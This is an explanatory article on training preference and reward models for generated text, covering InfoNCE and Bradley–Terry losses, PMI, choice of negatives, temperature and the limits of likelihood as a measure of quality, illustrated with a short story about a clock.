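# Contrastive Training for Models of Human Preference over Generated Text

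## What does it mean to model human judgements of text?

A preference model is a program that scores texts, or chooses between them, to predict which one people will judge better. Developers usually build one from a language model and train it contrastively, on examples in which one text should score higher than another. Companies use preference models to steer what their chatbots write, and researchers use them to grade stories and other writing that can't be checked against an answer key.

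In a very short story, a woman winds her dead father's clock every Sunday, although it has run ten minutes slow since his funeral. One Sunday she finds it stopped. One draft ends, "She wiped away a tear and smiled, knowing he would always be with her." Another ends, "She made tea, drank it, and set the clock going again, ten minutes slow." A reader prefers the second ending. A good model of this reader's judgement would score it above the first.

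### From text to numbers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01.

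Each additional token shrinks the product of token probabilities, so researchers usually take its logarithm and divide by the number of tokens. When people compare texts of different lengths, "likelihood" mostly means this average. Perplexity expresses the same average on another scale. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to a choice among seven equally likely tokens at each step, so low perplexity means predictable text.

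An encoder takes in a whole text and returns vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Jurafsky and Martin explain that encoders usually learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Given one vector for each of two texts, cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one, with higher scores getting larger shares. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27.

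Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a huge general collection of text, using a smaller set of examples, such as pairs of stories marked with the one readers preferred.

### What readers leave behind

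The simplest evidence the reader of the clock story can give is a choice between the two endings. The dataset then records which ending the reader chose and which they rejected, but not why, or whether they thought both were poor. Depending on the form the reader fills in, it may not record how strongly they preferred one either. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert contrasts two rating scales. One has five points, with "about the same" in the middle. The other, used for early versions of the chatbot Claude, had eight points and no middle, so raters had to favour one text. Most developers later reduce answers on either scale to chosen and rejected.

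An annotator's choice can also reflect a preference that hardly existed before they were asked to choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data on AI safety, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Questions of harm are probably a hard case, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The choice between two competent endings to the same story falls somewhere between these two cases.

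A reader given four endings instead of two could rank them. A ranking of four contains six pairwise choices, so it uses the reader's time efficiently, but it doesn't show how far apart the endings are. The top two may be almost tied and the last one dreadful. Marks out of ten would show these gaps, but people find them hard to give and disagree about them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares ratings of written and spoken versions of the same material, reports an agreement of 0.241 between single raters of text, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reaching good agreement would take about nine times as much annotation.

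Votes cost nothing to collect, because readers have already cast them for their own reasons. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, took theirs from a Reddit forum where members write stories in answer to a shared prompt. One prompt asked for a twist ending in fifty words or fewer, and the winner of that pair was a story about a singer who bows to thunderous applause and then starts washing her hair. What a vote count leaves out is who saw the losing story, and whether anyone who voted had read both. Fein and colleagues tried to repair some of this by filtering:

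- They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes, and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%.
- They kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the later one, so that a head start could not explain its lead.
- Because the winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

Such filters catch only the distortions that someone has thought of. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, which collects votes from the public on pairs of answers. The paper's list of possible biases includes an answer's style, its opening lines, and how quickly it appeared on the screen.

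Unlike the other forms of evidence, a written critique states which passage failed and how. "Could use more visual imagery" is one of the critiques in *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the story-critique model CARP. But a critique need not include an overall judgement of the story. A reader might make that remark about a story they loved, and critiques of two different stories do not rank them. Critiques are also scarce because they take time to write. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had critiques for 12,000 of the 60,000 preference pairs in its training data.

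### Four ways to score an ending

The easiest score to obtain requires no human readers. It is the likelihood a language model assigns to each ending, given the clock story. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes the same quantity inversely, as the average surprise per token. The tearful ending would very probably score higher on this measure, since thousands of stories about grief close with some version of it, but the reader chose the other ending.

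A bi-encoder such as CARP turns a passage into one vector and a critique into another, then scores how well they match by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. To use it on the clock story, somebody must first choose a critique to compare the text with. This choice matters a good deal because the tea ending might score highly against both "nicely restrained" and "nothing happens".

A scalar reward model scores a text without writing a critique. It is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number per text, and its developers fine-tune it on pairs so that the chosen text gets the higher number. It is called a reward model because its scores can serve as the reward when training a text generator. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the same course that only differences between the numbers carry meaning. If the tea ending scores 3.1 and the tearful ending 1.9, the prediction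 is the gap of 1.2, and scores of 103.1 and 101.9 would express the same prediction. A developer can't tell from the scores whether the tea ending won for its restraint or for its length.

In the last method, a language model writes its verdict. The prompt contains both endings, labelled A and B, and the model returns a letter, sometimes after reasoning. A model fine-tuned for this task is called a generative reward model. What it learns depends on the question in its training data. For example, *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its model to predict which of two stories "would receive more upvotes from the Reddit community", a question about one particular group of readers.

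Reasoning that comes with a verdict can be an advantage over a bare number. But Li and colleagues point out that, with only two possible answers, a model can write a bad critique and still pick the right answer, and that training that checks only the answer will then reinforce the bad critique as well.

A zero-shot judge is a general language model that does the same job from a prompt alone, without training on the task. Such judges tend to favour the text in one position, so Fein and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Nik Khah and Bahreini averaged over both orders too, but they used the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. This gives a graded answer and works even with models that cannot follow instructions. They also tested whether their judges could tell a story from the same words in random order. All seven models passed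 when asked which text was better, but one picked the scrambled words 87% of the time when asked which was more creative. The models were fairly small, with about 7 billion parameters, but the result shows that a judge's verdict can depend on which question it is asked.

### What the scores are for

One use of such a model is to compare writing systems by scoring many stories from each. Public leaderboards already use model judges to rank systems. Another use is to pick the best of several drafts. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranked them with a scalar reward model, a job that would have taken human readers weeks. Random errors matter less when comparing systems, because they largely cancel in an average over thousands of stories, but when picking a draft, a single badly overrated one can be ranked first among 64.

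The most demanding use of a preference model is to train the generator itself. Ordinary language-model training imitates a collection of text, including its mediocre writing. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, which reports 2019 and 2020 experiments with music and poetry, sums up the alternative as "likeable, not likely". This approach trains one network to imitate human critics, then trains a second to write what the first scores highly. The first network is useful because people can supply thousands of choices, while the second network needs millions of scores. But those millions of scores also give the second network millions of chances to find texts that the first overrates.

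Older automatic measures cannot do these jobs for stories. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. If the tea ending is the reference, "She made tea, drank it, and set the clock on fire" shares nine of its eleven words with it. "Once the kettle had boiled, the pendulum swung again, late as ever" shares only "the" and "again", though it tells nearly the same ending. *StoryER* (2022) criticises overlap measures in general for rewarding surface resemblance and penalising paraphrase.

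Better paraphrase matching would not remove the difficulty, because the tearful draft and the tea draft are both legitimate ways to finish the story, as are countless others. The survey *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022) says there is no "golden answer" to what makes a good story. *OpenMEVA* (2021) compared automatic measures, including word overlap, with human ratings of stories. On some of these measures, a system with a slightly better score could quite possibly receive significantly worse human ratings.

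### Probable, fitting and preferred

People who discuss these scores often conflate three properties of a text: how probable it is, how well it fits its context, and how much people like it.

The tearful ending is probable, but it would be nearly as probable after a story about a dead grandmother or a lost dog, so it depends little on the clock. The tea ending is improbable on its own but far less so after this story, which introduces the clock and the ten minutes. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this kind of fit by comparing the probability of a text after its context with its probability in general. The tea ending could well have a higher PMI than the tearful one even though its likelihood is lower.

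A sentence that fits a story isn't necessarily one that readers prefer. "She took it to a repairer, who replaced the spring and charged her forty pounds" fits the story well, but our reader would probably find it flat. Conversely, "The fox was waiting at the gate, wearing his hat" might be a delightful last line for another story, but it doesn't fit this one. Nik Khah and Bahreini built tests on this difference, pairing each story with an intact story that answered another prompt.

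In conversation, too, people don't always prefer the more probable reply. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "I don't know", a common and reasonable reply that becomes tiresome if a chatbot gives it to everything.

What a model's training examples hold constant largely determines which of the three it learns. Both stories in a LitBench pair answer the same prompt, so fit to the prompt can explain only part of why one won. Most of what remains to be learned is what the forum's readers liked. CARP's examples pair a passage with a critique of it, and that critique counts as the right match whether it praises the passage or criticizes it.

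## How does a contrastive loss turn examples into a score?

A preference model's training data contain comparisons, not target scores. A comparison might record that one story ending was chosen over another, or set the critique written for a story beside critiques of other stories. A loss function gives each comparison a number, which is high when the model's current scores conflict with that comparison. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average of these numbers.

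### The formula

InfoNCE takes the scores of one positive and several negatives for the same context. It divides each score by a constant τ, the temperature, turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, and takes minus the natural logarithm of the positive's probability:

loss = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s₊ is the positive's score, and the sum covers every item in the comparison, including the positive.

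Suppose a model gives the tea ending, which the reader chose, a score of 2, the tearful ending 1, and the ending in which she takes the clock to a repairer 0. With τ = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.408. If the reader had chosen the tearful ending, the same scores would have produced a loss of 1.408. A model that scored all three endings equally would have a loss of log 3, or 1.099, whichever the reader chose.

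Now drop the repairer, so that only a chosen and a rejected ending remain, and keep τ at 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_chosen) gives:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected))) ) = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability. The loss is called the Bradley–Terry loss and is the usual choice for training reward models. If the preferred text scores 2 and the other scores 1, the sigmoid of the difference is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313.

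### From taste tests to captions

The two-item version is much older. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength. The chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the chance of winning is the sigmoid of the score difference. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s to rate tournament players. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later review of the field, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main applications.

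In a wine tasting, a statistician estimates a separate strength for each wine from its wins and losses, so a wine that no one has tasted gets no estimate. A reward model instead computes the score from the text, so once fitted, it can score an ending that no one has compared with another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers fit the model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

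People can also choose among more than two texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries, which spreads the effort of reading each prompt over more texts. Its loss is InfoNCE with three negatives and τ = 1, although the printed formula lacks the minus sign. The choices were hard. When Ziegler and colleagues made them themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For full rankings, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) mentions the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking of four as a choice of the best, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

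A softmax over several options assumes that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Suppose readers prefer the tea ending to the tearful one by two to one, and someone adds a second tea ending that differs by one word. The formula predicts 40% for each tea ending and 20% for the tearful one. Real readers would more likely split the tea vote between the two versions, leaving the tearful ending with a third of the total. The assumption may therefore fail when two of a generator's four drafts for a prompt are nearly the same.

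InfoNCE grew out of work on a different problem. A model that scores every possible text can turn its scores into probabilities only by dividing by a sum over all possible texts, which is usually far too large to compute. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, avoided this sum by training a model to distinguish real data from artificial noise. They showed that this recovers the right parameters even when the model's outputs do not add up to one.

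van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of one real item out of N, and named the loss InfoNCE. They wanted a model to learn what a stretch of speech or text has in common with what follows it, without having to reproduce every detail. Sohn had already used the same objective in 2016 under the name "multi-class N-pair loss", as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, acknowledge.

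Radford and colleagues used this loss to train CLIP, OpenAI's bi-encoder for images and captions, on 400 million pairs from the internet. Within each batch, the model had to match every image to its caption and every caption to its image, so the loss is called symmetric. A batch of 32,768 pairs supplied about a billion wrong pairings that nobody had to label. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. When they switched a simple version of that model to predicting only which caption belonged to which image, it learned to recognise objects four times as efficiently. Five years later, *Clipstral* (2026) uses the same symmetric loss for images, video and text in many languages.

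In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work. They derived a loss from InfoNCE that works with any number of rated answers. With two answers and all the weight on the better one, it becomes a Bradley–Terry loss on a language model's own probabilities.

### How training moves the scores

The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. Training moves each score in the opposite direction. For InfoNCE the gradients are:

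- for the positive, −(1 − p₊)/τ, where p₊ is the probability the model gives it;
- for each negative, pⱼ/τ.

They add up to zero. For the three endings, at two temperatures, they come to:

| Ending | Score | Probability, τ = 1 | Gradient, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.5 | Gradient, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea (positive) | 2 | 0.665 | −0.335 | 0.867 | −0.266 |
| Tearful | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.235 |
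| Repairer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.408 to 0.143, because halving the temperature has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every score. A lower temperature also concentrates the downward pressure on the closest rival, the tearful ending, which receives 73% of it at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.5. Mistakes also produce a larger loss. If the tearful ending had been the positive, its loss would have risen from 1.408 to 2.143.

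Temperature matters most in a bi-encoder, because cosine similarity can't go above 1 or below −1. In a batch of 32,768 with τ = 1, the right caption would get a probability of only 0.02% even if its similarity were 1 and every wrong caption's were −1. At τ = 0.01, a lead of just 0.1 over every wrong caption raises that to 40%. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn its own temperature, starting from 0.07. They capped 1/τ, which multiplies the similarities, at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) gives the final temperature for two of the released models as 0.01, which is exactly at this cap. A scalar reward model's scores are unbounded and can spread out as far as the data require, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use a temperature.

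With two items, both gradients have the size 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen text's score minus the rejected text's. This weight is 0.05 when the chosen text leads by 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.95 when the chosen text trails by 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore slightly wrong to describe the weight as largest for pairs with similar scores. The strongest corrections come from pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order. Some of these are the model's mistakes, and in others the annotator clicked the wrong button.

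### What the best possible score measures

We can find out what a score trained with InfoNCE measures by working out the probabilities that a perfect model would give.

Let x be the clock story. Draw one critique from those that readers might write about it, with probability p(y|x). Draw the negatives from some other distribution, q(y), and shuffle them all together. How probable is it that critique number i is the real one? In that case it came from p(y|x) and all the others came from q, so the probability is proportional to p(yᵢ|x) multiplied by q(y) for each of the others. Dividing every such product by q(y) for all the critiques leaves only a ratio for each:

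P(i is the positive) = r(yᵢ) / Σⱼ r(yⱼ), where r(y) = p(y|x) / q(y)

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The softmax has the same form as this expression, with exp(s/τ) in place of r, so the two agree when

s(x,y)/τ = log( p(y|x) / q(y) ) + c(x)

The last term, c(x), can be any number that depends only on the story. It multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor, so it cancels. Van den Oord and colleagues derive the ratio this way and point out that it does not depend on the number of negatives.

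With in-batch negatives, the wrong critiques come from other stories picked at random from the dataset. So q(y) is p(y), the frequency of the critique in the dataset, and the logarithm becomes log [p(y|x)/p(y)], which is the PMI of the critique and the story. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) arrives at PMI for both noise-contrastive estimation and InfoNCE.

Suppose "Nice pacing" makes up 2% of all critiques and 2% of the critiques readers would write about the clock story. Its PMI is log 1, or 0. Suppose "The clock says more than tears would" makes up only 0.001% of all critiques but 0.1% of the critiques of this story. Its PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. The remark about the clock scores higher even though readers of the story would write "Nice pacing" twenty times as often. A harsh remark about the clock would score equally high if it were just as specific to this story.

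Human choices lead to a different quantity. Suppose a share P of readers prefer the tea ending to the tearful one, and let d be the difference between the model's scores. The average Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d))

and it is lowest when σ(d) = P, that is, when

d = log( P / (1 − P) )

This is the log-odds of a reader preferring the tea ending. If 73% of readers prefer it, d is about 1. If 90% do, d is about 2.2, and if readers split evenly, d is 0. Conversely, scores of 3.1 for the tea ending and 1.9 for the other predict that 77% of readers would choose the tea ending. The average loss can't reach zero when readers disagree. With a 73% preference, its minimum is about 0.58, not far below the 0.69 of a model that gives each ending a 50% chance.

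Most datasets record only one verdict per pair, so the chosen text appears to be preferred 100% of the time. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores becomes. The gaps stay moderate because the same parameters must score thousands of similar pairs with conflicting verdicts, and because developers stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through their comparisons to avoid overfitting. A reward model's scores are therefore rough estimates of log-odds at best, even if all readers share one scale.

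A single score per text also requires that log-odds add up. If 73% of readers prefer ending A to ending B, and 73% prefer B to C, each preference corresponds to a score difference of 1. A then scores 2 higher than C, so 88% should prefer A to C. If readers actually favour C over A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry score fits perfectly if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. When they do not, the loss still has a minimum and training still produces a score for every text, but those scores can reverse the order that people would give on reflection.

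### The negatives decide the meaning

The same formula can therefore produce scores with different meanings for the tea ending, depending on the negatives. If the negatives are endings taken from other stories, a high score means that the tea ending belongs with the clock story. If the negative is the tearful ending that a reader turned down, a high score means that people prefer the tea ending.

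When researchers train image models contrastively, they usually treat two altered copies of one picture as a positive pair, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead asked a visual question-answering model to describe a picture and then a distorted copy of it. They used the answer about the original as the chosen text and the answer about the copy as the rejected one. They observe that InfoNCE with a single negative has nearly the same form as the preference loss, and that the main difference is what counts as a negative.

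Mixing up the two cases can badly hurt a model's performance. In *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024) studied 5.7 million choices by players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, who built decks by taking one card at a time from a pack of up to 15. They first trained a model the way Radford and colleagues had trained CLIP, treating each deck as an image and the chosen card as its caption, but it performed poorly.

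One reason is that most of the negatives in such a batch were never offered to the player who made the choice. A player who took a dragon from one pack did not reject the goblin that somebody else took from another. Players also seldom take weak cards, so these cards rarely appear in a batch of chosen cards, and the model learns little about their weakness. Another reason is that in-batch negatives remove general popularity from the score, and general popularity is a large part of what a preference model should predict. If players put a very strong card into 30% of all decks, and into 30% of decks like this one, its PMI is zero, although they may take it almost every time they see it. An ending that readers would love after any story has the same problem.

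Bertram and colleagues kept the softmax but restricted the negatives to the other cards in the same pack. Their model did better than the unaltered CLIP method.

### Why scores for different prompts have no common zero

In preference data, both texts in a pair normally answer the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores the two clock endings 3.1 and 1.9, and two endings of a story about a fox 0.4 and −0.8. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores in each pair, so adding 5 to both fox scores would not change it. We therefore can't reliably conclude that readers would prefer the clock ending scored 3.1 to the fox ending scored 0.4.

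This is the term c(x) again. When comparisons link a set of texts, directly or through other texts, they fix the scores except for one shared constant. No comparison links the clock endings to the fox endings, so each story has its own constant. In practice the constants won't be random, since the same parameters compute all the scores, but nothing in the data corrects them. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all prompts. This sets the overall level but does not align one prompt's scores with another's.

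How much the constant matters depends on how the scores are used. When a developer picks the best of 64 drafts for one prompt, the constant is the same for every draft and doesn't affect the choice. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further, arguing that a reward model only needs to put texts in the right order, whatever the size of the gaps between their scores. Comparing two writing systems by their average scores is also safe if both answer the same prompts. If they answer different prompts, the difference in averages may mostly reflect the prompts.

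In theory, the symmetric loss removes the problem. It also trains the model to match each caption to its image, and adding a constant to all of one image's scores would distort those matches. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states that the best score is PMI plus a single constant for the whole dataset. Preference data rarely allow matching in both directions, because readers choose an ending for a given story, never the reverse. Bertram and colleagues had to drop the second direction from their loss for the same reason.

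Another remedy is to add comparisons that contain no positive, together with a "none of these" option whose weight is fixed. The model is then penalized for raising all the scores for one context. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, call this option an anchor and prove that it fixes the score at the true ratio. The anchor made their estimates of shared information much more accurate, but it did not improve the learned representations' performance on other tasks.

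Chen and colleagues found that the level does matter when the scores are built from a generator's own probabilities. In that case, a loss based only on differences lets even the best answer's score fall during training, as long as the others fall faster. Their alternative, based on noise-contrastive estimation, prevents this by evaluating each answer separately.

### Harder negatives, and more of them

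A negative is hard if the model gives it nearly as high a score as the positive. Hard negatives are useful because they produce larger gradients, whereas an ending with a probability of 0.0001 contributes almost nothing to the correction. If every negative for the clock story came from a car manual, the model would soon tell them from the positive by vocabulary and then stop learning.

Hard negatives also change what the score measures. Suppose every negative critique comes from another story about grief. Then q(y) describes critiques of grief stories, and mentioning grief doesn't raise a critique's score, since the negatives mention it too. Anything the positive and the negatives have in common doesn't affect the score.

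van den Oord and colleagues measured this effect in speech. Their model heard part of a recording and had to pick out the sounds that came next from a set of other snippets. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify individual speech sounds from what the model had learned. When the negatives came from a mixture of speakers, and never from the same recording, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time. When they came from other recordings of the same speaker, it was right 64.6% of the time, and when they came only from the same recording, 65.2%. The probable explanation is that a model can often reject a stranger's snippet by the voice, without learning anything about the sounds of speech.

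A negative can also be too hard, or hard in an unhelpful way. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the model started at 30.5 points on a test of answering questions about pictures. Training with rejected answers from mirrored pictures raised its score to 33.7, while moderately noisy pictures raised it to 37.2 and very noisy ones to only 34.6. An answer from a mirrored picture may be as good as the original answer, and training then teaches the model to reject a good answer. Large batches carry a similar risk, because the more critiques a batch contains, the more of them will fit the clock story as well as its own critique does, and the loss still treats them as wrong.

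One reason to use more negatives is that they raise the limit on how much information the loss can measure. In a choice among 4 items, a perfect model gains at most log 4, or 2 bits, over guessing. Ryu and colleagues calculate a tighter limit. If the positives for some context have an average PMI of 2 bits, a comparison of 4 items can measure at most 1.19 bits, and a comparison of 64 items can measure at most 1.93. The same score is optimal in both cases, but a small set seldom includes a negative close enough to the positive to test a fine distinction.

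Larger batches mostly give better results in practice, but temperature matters too. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* used CLIP's scores to filter training data, and the filter generally worked better with larger batches, up to the 32,768 used to train CLIP. Other researchers found that training CLIP further with its original loss made it worse. They blamed a shortage of negatives, since even a batch of 2,048 did not help. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) repeated this training with the temperature fixed at 0.01, and accuracy rose above the original model's at every batch size from 128 to 2,048. The result shows that a wrong temperature can look like a lack of negatives, but not that a batch of 128 would have been enough from the start, because this model had already learned from very large batches.

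### Losses with a margin

A margin loss replaces the logarithm with a simple threshold. The positive has to lead the negative by at least a fixed amount m, and once it does, the loss is zero:

loss = max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋))

With scores of 2 and 1 and a margin of 1, the margin loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training. The Bradley–Terry loss for the same scores is still 0.313, so training continues to widen the gap. Bi-encoders often use the triplet loss, a version of the margin loss that compares distances between vectors instead of scores. Rei and colleagues introduced COMET, a metric for machine translation, in 2020. Its ranking version is trained with a triplet loss to place the better of two translations closer than the worse one, by a set margin, to both the original sentence and a human reference translation.

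With a margin loss, the score gap for a single pair reflects which text most readers prefer, but not how large the majority is. If 51% of readers prefer the tea ending, the average loss is lowest when the gap equals m exactly, and the same is true if 99% prefer it. The Bradley–Terry loss would put the gaps at 0.04 and 4.6. Losing the size of the majority may not matter for ranking drafts, but it makes margin-loss scores useless for predicting how many readers will agree with a verdict. On the card data, Bertram and colleagues' model, trained with a softmax loss, also outperformed an earlier model trained with the triplet loss, although the two networks differed in structure as well.

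Developers can also put a margin inside the Bradley–Terry loss, as −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected − m). A margin of 1 on every pair would raise the best score gap for a 73% preference from 1.0 to about 1.6, so the gap would no longer equal the log-odds. It is more interesting to vary the margin from pair to pair, which *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for because the ordinary loss treats all pairs alike, whether the chosen text was slightly better or far better. This objection would matter little with many votes on each pair, because a larger majority already produces a larger gap. But a single vote doesn't show how strong the preference is, so the margin has to be based on something else, such as an annotator's note that one ending was much better than the other.

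## Can a language model's own probabilities measure quality?

Contrastive losses need people to compare texts, which takes time. A language model can assign a probability to any text without these comparisons. Probability is a useful guide to quality, but readers don't reliably prefer the more probable of two texts, so developers still need preference data. They can also train the model's probabilities on that data, which turns a text generator into a preference model.

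### Three ways to count the same probabilities

Suppose a language model scores three endings to the clock story. The log-probabilities in this table are made up, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Ending | Tokens | Bytes | Total log-probability | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She wept." | 3 | 9 | −12 | −4.00 | −1.33 |
| "She made tea, drank it, and set the clock going again, ten minutes slow." | 18 | 72 | −45 | −2.50 | −0.63 |
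| "Afterwards, everything remained unchanged." | 6 | 42 | −18 | −3.00 | −0.43 |

Each of the last three columns has a different winner.

Each additional token lowers the total log-probability, so "She wept." scores higher mainly because it is short. The extreme case is an empty string, which is often the most probable output of a translation model, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) mention in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*.

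Dividing by the number of tokens removes this automatic penalty and puts the tea ending first. But the result depends on how the model's vocabulary splits words into tokens. If it splits a rare surname into four tokens, the last three are almost certain once the first has appeared, which raises the average. For the same reason, we can't fairly compare models with different vocabularies by their scores per token.

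Dividing by bytes solves that problem, because a text has the same number of bytes whichever model scores it. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte. But this measure favours long words, and the flattest of the three endings now ranks first. Changing the divisor has changed the top-ranked ending twice, without any reader judging which ending is better.

Averaging surprise over tokens still gives misleading scores for very short texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured this average in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. One model in their study answered a story prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token and so looked highly unpredictable. The first tokens of any text are hard to predict when the scoring model has no information about the subject, and a one-word story has no later tokens to bring the average down. Nik Khah and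 Bahreini solved this by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

### Phrases that are likely after any story

Likelihood also favors generic comments, and dividing by length does not correct this. "This is boring" is a common thing to write about a story, so a language model will give it a fairly high probability after any story, boring or not. Suppose its log-probability is −8 after the clock story, while that of "The clock says more than tears would" is −21. Per token, the scores are −2.7 and −3.0, so the generic comment still scores higher.

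PMI, which InfoNCE learns with in-batch negatives, corrects for this, and we can also compute it from a language model without any training. We run the model again with a neutral opening, such as "A reader's comment on a story:", in place of the clock story, and subtract this general log-probability from the one given the story:

| Critique | Log-probability after the clock story | Log-probability in general | PMI |
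|---|---|---|---|
| "This is boring" | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| "The clock says more than tears would" | −21 | −30 | 9 |
| "The dragon deserved better" | −32 | −24 | −8 |

The negative PMI of the remark about the dragon means that the story makes it less probable than it is in general.

PMI still measures fit rather than approval, and the correction depends on the neutral opening, because changing its wording changes the general probabilities. PMI can also reward bad text if we use it to score endings instead of critiques. An ending that copies the story's first sentence word for word is very improbable in general, but language models often give a high probability to words that have just appeared. The copied ending could therefore have a very high PMI, although no reader would want it.

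### The likelihood trap

Repetition is a problem for plain likelihood too. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The sentences covered a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Average ratings rose with total log-probability up to −58.09, then fell as it increased further. They call this the likelihood trap. If the sentences were 30 tokens long, like the samples in the rest of the study, the turning point was at about −1.9 per token, or a perplexity of about 7.

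One of the paper's examples begins with a complaint about a company's phone menu. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 is a jumble of names and broken email addresses, one at −86 is an ordinary sentence, and one at −23 repeats the complaint almost word for word. Ranking by likelihood correctly puts the jumble last, but it puts the repetition ahead of the ordinary sentence.

When Zhang and colleagues drew samples from GPT-2 in the ordinary way, fewer than 0.5% lay beyond the turning point. The risk grows when a developer selects for likelihood. If a developer draws 64 drafts of equal length and keeps the most probable, that draft will lie beyond the turning point if any of the 64 does, and the chance of this could be as high as 27%. A search for the single most probable text leads directly to text beyond the turning point.

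Zhang and colleagues built a sampling method that discarded every text beyond the turning point and favoured the most probable of the rest. It still performed poorly against methods that choose one token at a time, so likelihood was a weak guide to quality even where the two generally rise together.

Meister and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. The information in a text is its negative log-probability, and a model's entropy is the average information of the texts it would produce. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, which carries 51 nats of information. But almost every run that occurs in practice has roughly 60 heads and carries close to the entropy of 67 nats, so someone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a trick.

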